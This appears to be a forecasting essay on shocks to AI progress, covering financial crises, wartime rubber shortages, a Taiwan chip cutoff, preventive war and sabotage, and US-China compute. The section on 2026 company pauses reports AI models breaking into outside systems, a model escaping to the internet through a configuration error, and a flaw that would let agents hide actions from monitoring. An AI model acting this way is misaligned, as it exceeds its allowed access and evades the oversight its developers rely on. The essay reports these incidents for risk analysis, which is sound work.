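A financial crisis might only slow technological progress, because it doesn't lead governments to set up research agencies as a war can. Using data from 190 countries, Cerra and Saxena found in *Growth Dynamics* (2008) that output was usually still well below its earlier path ten years after a banking crisis. A smaller economy has less to spend on research, but the lost output doesn't measure the effect on technology.

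*Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence* (Anzoategui, Comin, Gertler and Martinez, 2019) models the American economy with companies that must spend money to develop a technology and then spend more to adopt it. When demand falls, they do less of both. In the model, this response accounts for a significant part of the productivity slowdown after the 2008 crisis. Slow adoption would matter to AI developers even if research continued, because their customers' payments help to buy the next generation of chips.

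The 1930s are the main counterexample. Manufacturing TFP grew by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941, faster than in most other periods, even though the American economy went through its worst depression. Rockoff, in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, finds this rise as surprising as the wartime fall. Productivity rose partly because research needed few people and companies valued them. Chemists and engineers generally kept their jobs while construction workers lost theirs, according to Coolidge Review's *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*. Research employment in manufacturing more than doubled between 1933 and 1940.

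The Depression did not necessarily cause this progress. Companies were still exploiting discoveries from the 1920s, and they might have advanced faster in a healthy economy. Studies that compare places the crisis hit harder with places it hit less hard give better evidence of its effects.

Nanda and Nicholas found in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?* (2014) that companies with research laboratories produced fewer and less important patents when local banks were in trouble, especially in industries that needed a lot of capital. The national effect was much smaller, because many research companies were in counties where the banks survived or in industries that needed less capital.

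In *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (2023), Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti studied who did the inventing. In the places hit hardest, independent inventors patented much less, and their numbers stayed low for decades. Large companies patented more and hired many of the young inventors who would previously have worked alone. The crisis thus moved invention into large companies, which helps explain how national progress continued while many inventors lost their funding.

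AI developers today look more like the capital-intensive companies in Nanda and Nicholas's study than like a 1930s chemistry laboratory. A chemist needed a salary and some equipment, whereas a leading AI developer needs billions of dollars of chips every year. If funding collapsed, its researchers might well find jobs at a richer company, as many inventors did in the 1930s, but they would have less compute to share than they had expected. The 1930s are therefore weak evidence that AI progress would continue through a financial crisis without slowing.

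### How the United States replaced its rubber

None of these cases involves the sudden loss of an input that nobody can replace quickly. *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026) describes a closer parallel to losing Taiwan's chips. When Japan overran South-East Asia in early 1942, the United States lost 97% of its natural rubber supply. About 70% of the rubber it used went into tyres, including those on military trucks and aircraft. The countries still open to the Allies produced enough natural rubber in a year to cover about two weeks of American consumption.

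The United States had prepared badly for a danger that had been obvious for years. Its rubber stockpile peaked at about 634,000 long tons in April 1942, enough for ten months at the 1941 rate of consumption. Jesse Jones, who was in charge of the purchases, had held back because he hoped for lower prices and didn't want to waste public money. In February 1941 he also cancelled a plan to build synthetic rubber plants, saying that only an extraordinary emergency would justify the cost.

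After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US government built 51 synthetic rubber plants. They produced about 1.34 million long tons during the war, but did not produce large quantities until late 1943. Almost every product also required some natural rubber, and the natural stockpile had fallen below 94,000 long tons by the end of 1944. *Keep on Scrapping* (Rockoff, 2007) found that salvage drives for rubber and other materials had less economic effect than popular accounts suggest.

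American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program* calls the plants a triumph of industrial policy. Field thinks a larger stockpile would have been safer and cheaper. He estimates that buying and storing the same amount of natural rubber before the war would have cost $780 million, compared with about $2.16 billion for building the synthetic plants and running them for two years. He assumes that such large purchases wouldn't have raised the price, which seems doubtful, but even if the price of rubber had doubled, the stockpile would have cost $1.38 billion. The programme was an impressive response to the shortage, but buying more rubber earlier could have made most of it unnecessary.

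AI is less exposed than rubber was in one way, because accelerators last for years. But lost chip production would be harder to replace. American oil and chemical companies could build synthetic rubber plants with domestic equipment and known chemistry, whereas new leading-edge chip plants need machines from a single Dutch company and take years to reach full production. A stockpile of accelerators would also lose value quickly as designs improved. Building spare plants outside Taiwan before a war is better insurance, though in peacetime they would look as wasteful as the synthetic rubber plants did to Jones.

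### Could a state programme speed up AI without new chips?

In 1940 the American government could speed up research with fairly small sums because it had been spending so little. AI already receives far more money. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 would match the whole research budget of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, in 2022 prices, every four or five days. It would match the cost of the Manhattan Project, about $2 billion at the time or very roughly $35 billion today, in under three weeks. If Taiwan's chip plants were closed, these companies couldn't buy many more chips with extra money.

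A wartime government could still do things that private companies can't. It could replace investors who had pulled out, order power stations and data centres built without the usual permits, and make rival companies share their methods. Most importantly, it could take working accelerators away from advertising, entertainment and competing AI projects and give them to one team. This might give the leading project much more compute without increasing the world's total.

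The next table is an illustrative calculation of what that would be worth. It assumes that all chip deliveries stop for 20 months and a state programme starts on the first day. The second column shows how long the programme would have more compute than the leading company would have had without the war, assuming a ten-month doubling time and 10% attrition a year. The other columns use the earlier equation for algorithmic progress, with b set to 1 and no attrition. Doubling the number of experiments doubles the speed of research if λ is 1, and raises it by 41% if λ is 0.5.

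| Programme's compute at the start (leading company = 1) | Months ahead of the old trend | Gain in algorithmic efficiency after 20 months, λ = 1 | Same gain, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.1 times | 3.1 times |
| 2 | 9 | 5.2 times | 4.0 times |
| 3 | 14 | 7.3 times | 4.6 times |
| 5 | 21 | 11.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 9 | 28 | 19.8 times | 7.3 times |

Without a war, algorithms would become 8.1 times as efficient in the same period. If λ is 1, a programme with five times the leading company's compute would exceed that gain, and the war would speed up AI for a year or two. If λ is 0.5, even nine times the compute would not be enough. Nine times is also out of reach, since it would take every accelerator in use worldwide at the end of 2025. A programme with three to five times the leading company's compute is more plausible, though still very ambitious.

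War could speed up AI for a limited time if a government could pool chips within months and if research got much faster with more experiments. The advantage would then shrink, because the government can pool existing chips only once. If Taiwan's plants were destroyed and took three to seven years to replace, the government's AI programme would fall behind the pre-war trend long before it received many new accelerators.

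The table's assumptions about the start are also optimistic. The Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in the summer of 1942, and the first test came three years later, despite the project's exceptional priority. An AI programme could move much faster because it would already have working systems and trained teams. But lawyers and engineers might still need most of a year to combine data centres owned by competing companies. If the programme were highly classified, its researchers might also lose contact with useful outside work, as scientists did after 1914.

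In a war, officials might divert chips from AGI development to urgent military needs, such as analysing intelligence, guiding drones and defending computer networks. In 1942 Germany decided against an industrial effort to build an atomic bomb, partly because its leaders didn't expect one in time to affect the war. A government might put everything into reaching AGI first if it thought AGI was a year away, but if it expected to wait ten years, it would probably use its chips to run the AI it already had for the war effort. A war would therefore be more likely to speed up AGI if it began when AGI was already close.

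## Shocks that AI progress makes more likely

A rival state might attack because AGI is close, and an AI company might stop training because its latest model has broken into someone else's computers. The probability of either event depends on how capable AI is or how fast it is improving, so a forecaster can't estimate it by dividing the number of past events by the number of years.

### Hazards per year and hazards per step

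In a study of how humans might lose control of AI, Gan uses a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard accrues for every month that AI stays at a dangerous level. Step hazard accrues with every gain in capability, however long the gain takes. The same distinction works for wars and stoppages. Let F be AI capability on a scale from 0, where the danger begins, to 1 at AGI. The hazard rate is then

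h(t) = h₀ + a × F(t) + b × (rate of change of F)

Here h₀ covers shocks that have nothing to do with AI progress, a is the strength of the state hazard and b the strength of the step hazard. If F takes T years to rise from 0 to 1, the hazards add up to

H = h₀ × T + a × (average F) × T + b

and the chance of at least one shock is 1 − exp(−H). Faster progress shrinks the first two terms. It leaves b unchanged, because doubling the speed doubles the step hazard per month and halves the number of months.

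For example, suppose AI adds a hazard of 20% a year, but only during the two years before AGI. The cumulative hazard is 0.4, which gives a 33% chance of a shock whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2045, since the dangerous period moves with it. If AI made the same progress in six months, the chance would be under 10%. But if the hazard depends on the steps of progress and not on how long they take, the total stays at 0.4 and the chance stays at 33% at any speed.

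A hazard could also rise more than proportionally with the speed of progress. The last column of this illustrative table assumes that doubling the speed quadruples the hazard rate.

| Length of the dangerous period | 20% a year | Fixed hazard per step | Hazard rises with the square of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 55% | 33% | 18% |
| 2 years | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 year | 18% | 33% | 55% |
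| 6 months | 10% | 33% | 80% |

Hazards of this kind matter most to forecasters who expect AGI soon. The four shocks in the earlier table of working rates had a combined rate of 10.85% a year. Adding the two dangerous years raises the chance of a shock from 20% to 46% if AGI is two years away, but only from 66% to 77% if it is ten years away.

### Why shifting power can cause war

Preventive war is war begun to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. The standard theory comes from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful settlement should always leave both better off than fighting. Fearon argued that states sometimes fail to reach one partly because a state whose power is growing can't commit to honouring today's bargain once it is stronger. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that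 this problem becomes severe when power shifts quickly and by a large amount.

In a simplified version, two states contest something worth 1 a year, and all later years together are worth V. The declining state would win a war with probability p today but only q next year. If they fight, the two sides together lose c.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect p × (1 + V), minus its own costs. If it waits, the rising state can give it the whole prize for this year. From next year, though, the rising state will reject any division that is worse for it than war on its new, better terms. No bargain can then prevent war if

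(p − q) × V > (1 − p) + c

The left side is what the declining state loses by waiting. The right side is the most the rising state can add to the declining state's share this year, plus the losses from war that peace avoids.

Suppose V is 10, p is 50% and c is 3. The right side is then 3.5, so war is unavoidable if the declining state's chance of winning will drop by more than 35 percentage points in one year. A drop from 50% to 10% would be enough. If the same drop took four years, at ten points a year, the left side would be 1 each year and the two states could keep renegotiating. The hazard of preventive war may therefore rise steeply with the speed of AI progress, as in the last column of the table above.

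High costs of war make the condition harder to meet. If c were 20, as it might be between nuclear powers, even a drop from 50% to zero in a single year would not meet it.

### When would a rival attack an AGI project?

The rival would first have to believe that AGI brings a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) traces the incentive for preventive war to this belief, which many leaders may not hold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers without direct evidence will dismiss the idea as science fiction, which would make them careless about losing control of AI but less likely to start a war. As the newsletter Import AI points out, teaching policymakers how powerful AI could become might make war more likely.

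Fearon thinks the belief would be wrong. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) uses "AGI" loosely for anything from current systems to superintelligence. To escape nuclear retaliation, he argues, a state with AGI would have to destroy every hidden missile, submarine and bomber at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. Its opponent could respond with decoys or by hiding bombs in the attacker's territory. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. In the terms of the simplified model, AGI would barely change q for a nuclear power defending its vital interests, and c would stay enormous.

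This argument is strong, but it concerns what AGI would really do. Karl Mueller of RAND stresses in the same collection that leaders act on their expectations. A false belief that a rival will soon be able to disarm them could be enough to prompt an attack. Even so, Mueller doubts that Beijing would necessarily want to attack. It might let American companies reach AGI first, steal the results and try to put them to better use.

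The rival would also have to see the advantage coming. The think tank IAPS, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects China to follow American AI closely, because American projects are probably too insecure to keep it out. But influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might have good information and still draw the wrong conclusion. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, but leaders might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly.

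An attack would also have to work. Mueller lists many possible targets, including data centres, chip plants, power stations, the models themselves and the people who build them. Damaging some of them is easy, but stopping a whole programme is much harder. As a rough illustration, if a company's compute doubles every ten months and it can keep buying chips at that pace, destroying half its accelerators sets its compute back by ten months. Destroying a fifth sets it back by about three. An attacker seeking a delay of several years would have to destroy nearly everything or keep attacking, and repeated attacks look much more like war.

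Finally, the rival would have to distrust any promise to share the benefits or leave it alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise credible. This would be very difficult if adversaries were confident that America would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to crush them. More realistically, they would be unsure about both, and modest reassurance might be enough to keep their fear below the level at which they would attack.

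If the four conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being met, all four would hold only about 6% of the time. But they aren't independent, because a visible burst of self-improvement would convince sceptics and remove doubts about timing at the same time.

In their RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) also judge such a war unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The theory suggests this is because a state that alone has AGI is as strong as it will ever be relative to its rivals and no longer has to guess whether the technology works. A war to keep a monopoly would come after AGI, so it would affect the length of takeoff more than the date of AGI.

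Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether rapid AI development is dangerous (Kreps et al.). Kreps sees the main danger in a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is. A quick transition would shorten that period, so she thinks a fast and open race could be safer. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that racing makes companies and states cut corners on safety and security. Both dangers probably exist, and no one has measured which is larger.

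### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage takes fewer resources than war and is much easier to deny. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a strategy on it, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this strategy, states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid to dominate AI, and the expectation of sabotage should deter every state from making one.

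The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a government could easily misjudge whether a rival's training run is a bid for dominance. Retaliation in kind might not deter much either. Mueller, citing *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), warns that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice part of its own AI industry to cripple a stronger one. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive attack altogether and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

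The strategy changes the kind of shock a forecaster should expect. If the threat works, projects advance more cautiously and the growth rate is a little lower throughout. If it fails, AI companies suffer a series of outages lasting weeks or months. Mueller notes that when an attack costs almost nothing, even a tiny chance of success can make it worth trying. Small acts of sabotage are therefore much more likely than missile strikes.

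American analysts now discuss both in public. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by the former White House official Jacob Stokes. It recommends a scenario exercise in which American officials would work out when and how they might block a Chinese AGI project. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation and calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option. The headline makes this sound like a plan to bomb China, which goes well beyond the think tank's recommendation.

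In Chinese state media, Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* compared such talk to terrorism and warned that the ideas could become official policy. An exercise meant to prepare for a crisis can thus strengthen a rival's belief that it will be attacked. CNAS itself doubts that reaching AGI first would automatically bring dominance. It says AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley.

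### The company pauses of 2026

AI itself has already caused stoppages. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents were being tested when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

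OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. The company says meeting its new security standards has caused great cost and delay to frontier research. In August it also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold then, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* dates the run's restart to 28 August.

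In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments, and the agents found flaws its engineers hadn't known about. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside evaluators found more flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

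Anthropic's delay had a different cause. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January. He said that no incident prompted the decision and that the company would delay longer if safety work was not far enough along by then. Smaller research projects continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security.

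| Start | Company | What stopped | Cause | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Research runs with code execution or internet tools | Attack on Hugging Face | Varied by project |
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Tighter security and monitoring | Two weeks |
| Summer | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Tighter security and monitoring | Until 28 August |
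| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Model reached the internet | 11 days |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Higher safety standards | At least six weeks |

These pauses are short compared with the halts that a war could cause. OpenAI's two training pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, total 25 days, or 7% of a year. Chips kept arriving during the pauses, so the company could make up some of the lost time. But 25 days is 27% of the three months from July to September. If stoppages continued at that rate, a modeller could represent them as slower average growth instead of as rare jumps. Two pauses at one company in three months, though, are too few to give a reliable rate.

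The hazard probably has a state component, because thousands of agents at work every day have thousands of chances to escape, and a step component, because each stronger model may find routes that its predecessor missed. Repairs reduce the danger only until a model finds the next flaw. RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent in a world that relies on autonomous agents.

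Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next one, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). If new models arrive every six months, 14 days is 8% of the cycle. If AI research speeds up and they arrive every two months, it is 23%. Amodei has recommended a wait of 60–90 days, which would fill the whole two-month cycle. Older models can keep working during the wait, so progress would slow by less than these percentages, but the wait would take up more of each cycle as takeoff gets faster.

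A government-ordered halt would be a larger shock than a company's own pause. A company can end its pause whenever it chooses, and competitors and investors push it to do so. KTVU quotes Amodei as saying that a full stop is "both infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. A serious accident could persuade a government to order a longer halt for everybody.

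### Faster booms and larger falls

Expectations of AI progress attract investment, and the more chip orders depend on expected growth, the further they can fall. Suppose companies have 100 accelerators, lose 10 a year to attrition and order enough to meet the demand they expect next year. If they expect demand to grow by 130%, about the rate of a ten-month doubling, they order 140. If they then lower their forecast to 65%, they order 75, which is 46% fewer, even though demand is still rising quickly.

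The next table is an illustrative comparison of this boom with a slower one.

| Expected growth in demand | Orders | Orders if expected growth halves | Orders if expected growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 40 | 25 (−38%) | 10 (−75%) |
| 130% a year | 140 | 75 (−46%) | 10 (−93%) |

AI progress therefore raises the possible size of a crash more clearly than its probability, because progress also brings in revenue, which makes the investment safer. The risk of a crash depends on the gap between what AI earns and what investors expected. A much better model can close that gap by earning more, or widen it by raising expectations further.

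There is little current evidence on this. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price about a week after its record stock-market listing in November 2026, according to UNN, but newly listed shares often fall. A long safety pause could also disappoint investors who had paid for rapid growth, and the company would then lose funding as well as time.

A crash would probably matter little to a very fast takeoff. By the rough timings given earlier, buyers might take three to nine months to reduce chip orders, and deliveries would fall after that. If the dangerous period lasted only six months, AGI could arrive before the drop in investment had much effect on compute.

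### AI and pandemic risk

The estimated 2–3% annual probability of a pandemic with COVID-19's death toll excludes deliberate releases and laboratory accidents, which are the risks that AI could increase. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI systems with expert knowledge of viruses would make deliberate releases easier for rogue actors. Fearon worries more about individuals, small groups and accidents than about governments, which have to fear retaliation and infection of their own people.

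The evidence in 2026 justifies concern but doesn't give a reliable estimate. Fearon cites a 2025 review which found experts divided on whether AI could help anyone design an effective pandemic pathogen. Someone with the knowledge would still need to do practical work on a large scale, which is difficult and easier for governments to detect. AI may also speed up vaccines and treatments. Modellers can still test how much the uncertainty matters. If AI added one percentage point to a natural rate of 2.5% a year, the chance of such a pandemic within ten years would rise from 22% to 30%.

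Misuse of capable AI systems is mostly a state hazard, since the danger lasts for as long as people can misuse them. Reaching AGI sooner shortens the period of exposure before AGI, but the danger continues afterwards unless defences improve.

### What could lower the hazards

Secrecy can delay a preventive attack, because a rival won't act on progress it can't see. It also makes reassurance harder, because a government that knows nothing about a rival's project may assume the worst, which is the danger Kreps describes. If IAPS is right about American security, secrecy would hide progress from the public and allies better than from Chinese intelligence.

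Deterrence should work best against large attacks. No country could bomb American data centres anonymously, and the United States could retaliate with conventional or nuclear forces. China can deter such attacks in a similar way. A cyberattack that looks like an ordinary fault is much harder to deter, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry able to survive attacks, as the superpowers did with their nuclear forces in the Cold War. A rival gains less from attacking an industry that can recover quickly, and an attack that happens anyway causes a shorter delay. But spare capacity and tight security take money and time from AI development even if nobody ever attacks.

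Agreements could reduce several hazards at once. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to show that shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could give rivals a reason to cooperate. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Verification is the main difficulty. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps et al. that civilian and military AI are so similar that inspectors would have to see each side's economic and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that make military systems recognisable.

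The benefit of an agreement depends partly on whether it also slows AI down. Suppose an agreement halves the 20% yearly hazard in the earlier example but slows AI enough to double the dangerous period to four years. The chance of a shock is still 33%. If the hazard instead comes with each step of AI progress, halving it lowers the chance to 18%, even though the period is two years longer.

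## Disruptions that change who leads in AI

A shock that slows AI progress everywhere can still change who is ahead, because countries and companies differ in how many accelerators they have, how many new ones they can get and where their money comes from. Losing Taiwan's chip plants would cut off most of the United States' supply of new accelerators. China makes a larger share of its own chips, but it would probably also lose the foreign chips and rented computing power that its best AI developers rely on.

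### The American lead in compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. That sevenfold lead is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter using the same data, puts the American share of new compute at 60–63% a year from 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

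Chinese companies also rent accelerators abroad, particularly in South-East Asia. IFP puts the compute available to China at 4.6 million H100 equivalents, of which about 1 million are rented. It expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027.

IFP estimates that the United States leads China in training compute by a factor of about 16. According to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, this should put American models about 13 months ahead, but Chinese developers recover roughly half of that gap through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. China denies American accusations of malicious distillation.

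### What each country could still make

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Together they will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100 equivalents. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign supplies, and the other 750,000 use a slower type of memory.

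Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's expected output. Chinese memory production should then grow quickly, and on optimistic assumptions Huawei could make 12–18 million H100e in 2030.

Lithography is a slower problem. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's processors, uses imported machines that print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these, immersion machines, focus the light through water and can make 7-nanometre chips, which TSMC began producing in 2018. China has never been able to buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for the newest generations.

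In June 2026, AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* used ASML's history to estimate when Chinese lithography machines will be in large-scale commercial use. One method matches China's current machines to older ASML machines. For example, a Chinese immersion prototype from 2025 seems about as advanced as ASML's machines of 2007, and ASML and TSMC needed another 8 to 11 years to reach 7 nanometres. The other method compares when each industry started work.

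| Chinese machine | Forecast from current machines | Forecast from the industry's start |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7-nanometre chips | 2033–2036 | 2032–2038 |
| EUV for 5-nanometre chips | 2037–2039 | 2038–2044 |

China could beat these dates because it knows which of ASML's approaches worked, has hired former ASML staff and can use AI in the research. But its suppliers are less experienced than ASML's were, and Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to test domestic machines. The ranges should probably be wider, because they are based on only one company's history.

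Newer reports support the earlier estimates for China's immersion machines. TrendForce (2026) reports that China has begun mass-producing them, although it plans to build only about five this year. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Its EUV prototype can generate extreme ultraviolet light but has not yet made a working chip.

The United States would still have TSMC's and Intel's plants in Arizona and Samsung's site in Texas. There seem to be no reliable public estimates of how many accelerators these could supply in a war. If Nvidia maintained a tenth of its 2026 output, in line with the share of leading-edge wafers made outside Taiwan, it would produce the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s a year, more than twice Huawei's output. Output could be much lower at first, because nearly all advanced packaging is done in Taiwan.

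### Why China might gain

The United States has more new chip supply to lose than China if a war stops production in Taiwan. Taiwan provided 94% of US imports of graphics processors as of January 2026, according to the consultancy Chmura. American export controls have already cut China off from Taiwan's best chips, as Lawfare points out, so China has less reason to protect Taiwan's plants. *Taiwan war timelines* adds that it would be hard to stop chip production in mainland China without bombing the factories there.

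A delay could also help China, even if the shock initially hurt China and the United States equally. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that America will win, assuming an intelligence explosion comes in the 2020s. It concedes that China would be in a strong position if the explosion came in the 2030s, when China could have better chips and would still have its energy advantage. A war that delayed takeoff by five years could therefore favour China even if it damaged no American data centres.

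### Why the American lead might last

China's compute depends heavily on American technology. IFP expects about 65% of the compute available to China in 2027 to come from chips designed in the United States. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025. If a war began, chips already in China would keep working, but new deliveries would mostly stop.

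Rented compute could disappear much faster. Losing the 1 million H100e rented abroad would cut China's total from 4.6 million to 3.6 million and widen the American lead from sixfold to nearly eightfold. The loss would be worse for advanced training. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters provide a third of the Chinese compute suitable for training the most advanced models.

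An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 already restricts these rentals. It requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more than a small cluster's worth of compute. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that losing all overseas compute might force the Chinese developer Moonshot to release major models more than a year apart, instead of about every six months. That estimate comes from one person familiar with the company. It is also unclear how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

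War would probably also make distillation harder, because American companies would try to block Chinese users. If IFP is right that distillation halves the lead, ending distillation could eventually restore the full 13-month lead, even if neither country's compute changed.

Chinese chip plants also depend on foreign equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML machines produce every advanced chip China makes, and a bill introduced in the US Congress in April would stop companies from servicing them. In a war, the Netherlands might stop the servicing even without such a law. China would then find it harder to expand production just when the US had lost access to Taiwan's chips, though the machines China already has wouldn't all fail at once.

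### How long catching up would take

Suppose the leader receives no new chips and loses some of its stock each year, while the rival's stock keeps growing. The two are equal after

years = ln(leader's stock / rival's stock) / (rival's growth rate + leader's attrition rate)

The formula uses continuous rates, so doubling every year is a growth rate of ln 2, or 0.69, and losing 10% a year is a loss rate of 0.11. The rival's growth rate is net of its own attrition. If the leader starts with six times the rival's stock and loses 10% a year while the rival's stock doubles every year, the rival catches up in ln 6 / (0.69 + 0.11), or about 2.2 years.

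If the leader keeps some production, the net rate at which its stock shrinks replaces its attrition rate in the formula. If its stock grows, the modeller subtracts that growth rate from the rival's. The table shows the results for a sixfold lead. In the last column, the rival's continuous growth rate is half as high, equivalent to growth of 41% a year.

| Leader's stock | Years if the rival doubles yearly | Years if the rival grows 41% a year |
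|---|---|---|
| Shrinks 10% a year | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Stays constant | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Grows 20% a year | 3.5 | 10.9 |
| Grows 41% a year | 5.2 | Never |

The formula uses the logarithm of the lead, so a larger lead has only a modest effect. A 16-fold lead raises the first answer from 2.2 years to 3.5.

Doubling every year looks too fast for China after a war. China would have to add about 5 million H100e in the first year, nearly six times Huawei's 2026 output. IFP expects China's compute to almost double in 2027, but 1.8 million of the 4.2 million increase comes from extra rentals abroad. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* describes a forecast by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur that implies growth of about 42% a year from 2026 to 2030. That rate is close to the table's last column, and the forecast presumably assumes no war.

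A constant growth rate also fits Chinese production badly, because most of the expected increase comes at the end of the decade. Suppose Taiwan's chip plants stop at the start of 2028, when China has the 8.8 million H100e that IFP expects and the United States has six times as much. China immediately loses the 2.8 million H100e it rents. Huawei then makes 1 million H100e in 2028, 4 million in 2029 and 15 million a year from 2030, while the United States makes none. Both countries lose 10% of their stock a year.

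Under these assumptions, China catches up near the end of 2031, almost four years after the plants stop. If Huawei reaches only 5 million a year from 2030, catching up takes almost seven years. Chips from other Chinese designers would shorten both times, and any American production would lengthen them. If rebuilding the lost capacity takes three to seven years, as estimated earlier, American supply could recover before China catches up. The outcome would depend mainly on whether China expanded memory production faster than the United States and its allies replaced Taiwan's plants.

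### Captured plants and a negotiated settlement

China could learn from captured TSMC plants even if it couldn't run them. Its EUV prototype reportedly contains parts salvaged from old ASML machines, and about 100 recent graduates are taking components apart to copy them. TSMC's plants would give them many complete EUV machines to study. That might help China build its own machines some years sooner, though probably not in time to affect an AI race decided around 2030.

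TSMC's engineers could be worth more to China than its machines. People in China's EUV project said the prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. According to *Taiwan war timelines*, China probably could not win the cooperation of TSMC's staff after a war, and the main result would probably be that everyone loses Taiwanese production.

A settlement over Taiwan could help China more than a conquest, because Taiwan's chip plants would keep running. To end a blockade, the United States might loosen export controls or give China access to technology from TSMC or ASML. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

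Three million H200s count as about three million H100e, so they would raise China's total from 4.6 million to 7.6 million. A sixfold American lead would shrink to 3.6-fold even though the US lost no compute. Such a deal would barely slow AI progress worldwide, so a forecaster who looked only at total compute could miss the change in the lead.

### Which companies would gain

Which companies gain depends on the kind of shock. If Taiwan's chip plants closed, companies that already owned large stocks of accelerators would gain an advantage over those that hoped to expand, even if the others had more cash. A funding crash would instead favour companies that could pay for new chips from their own profits.

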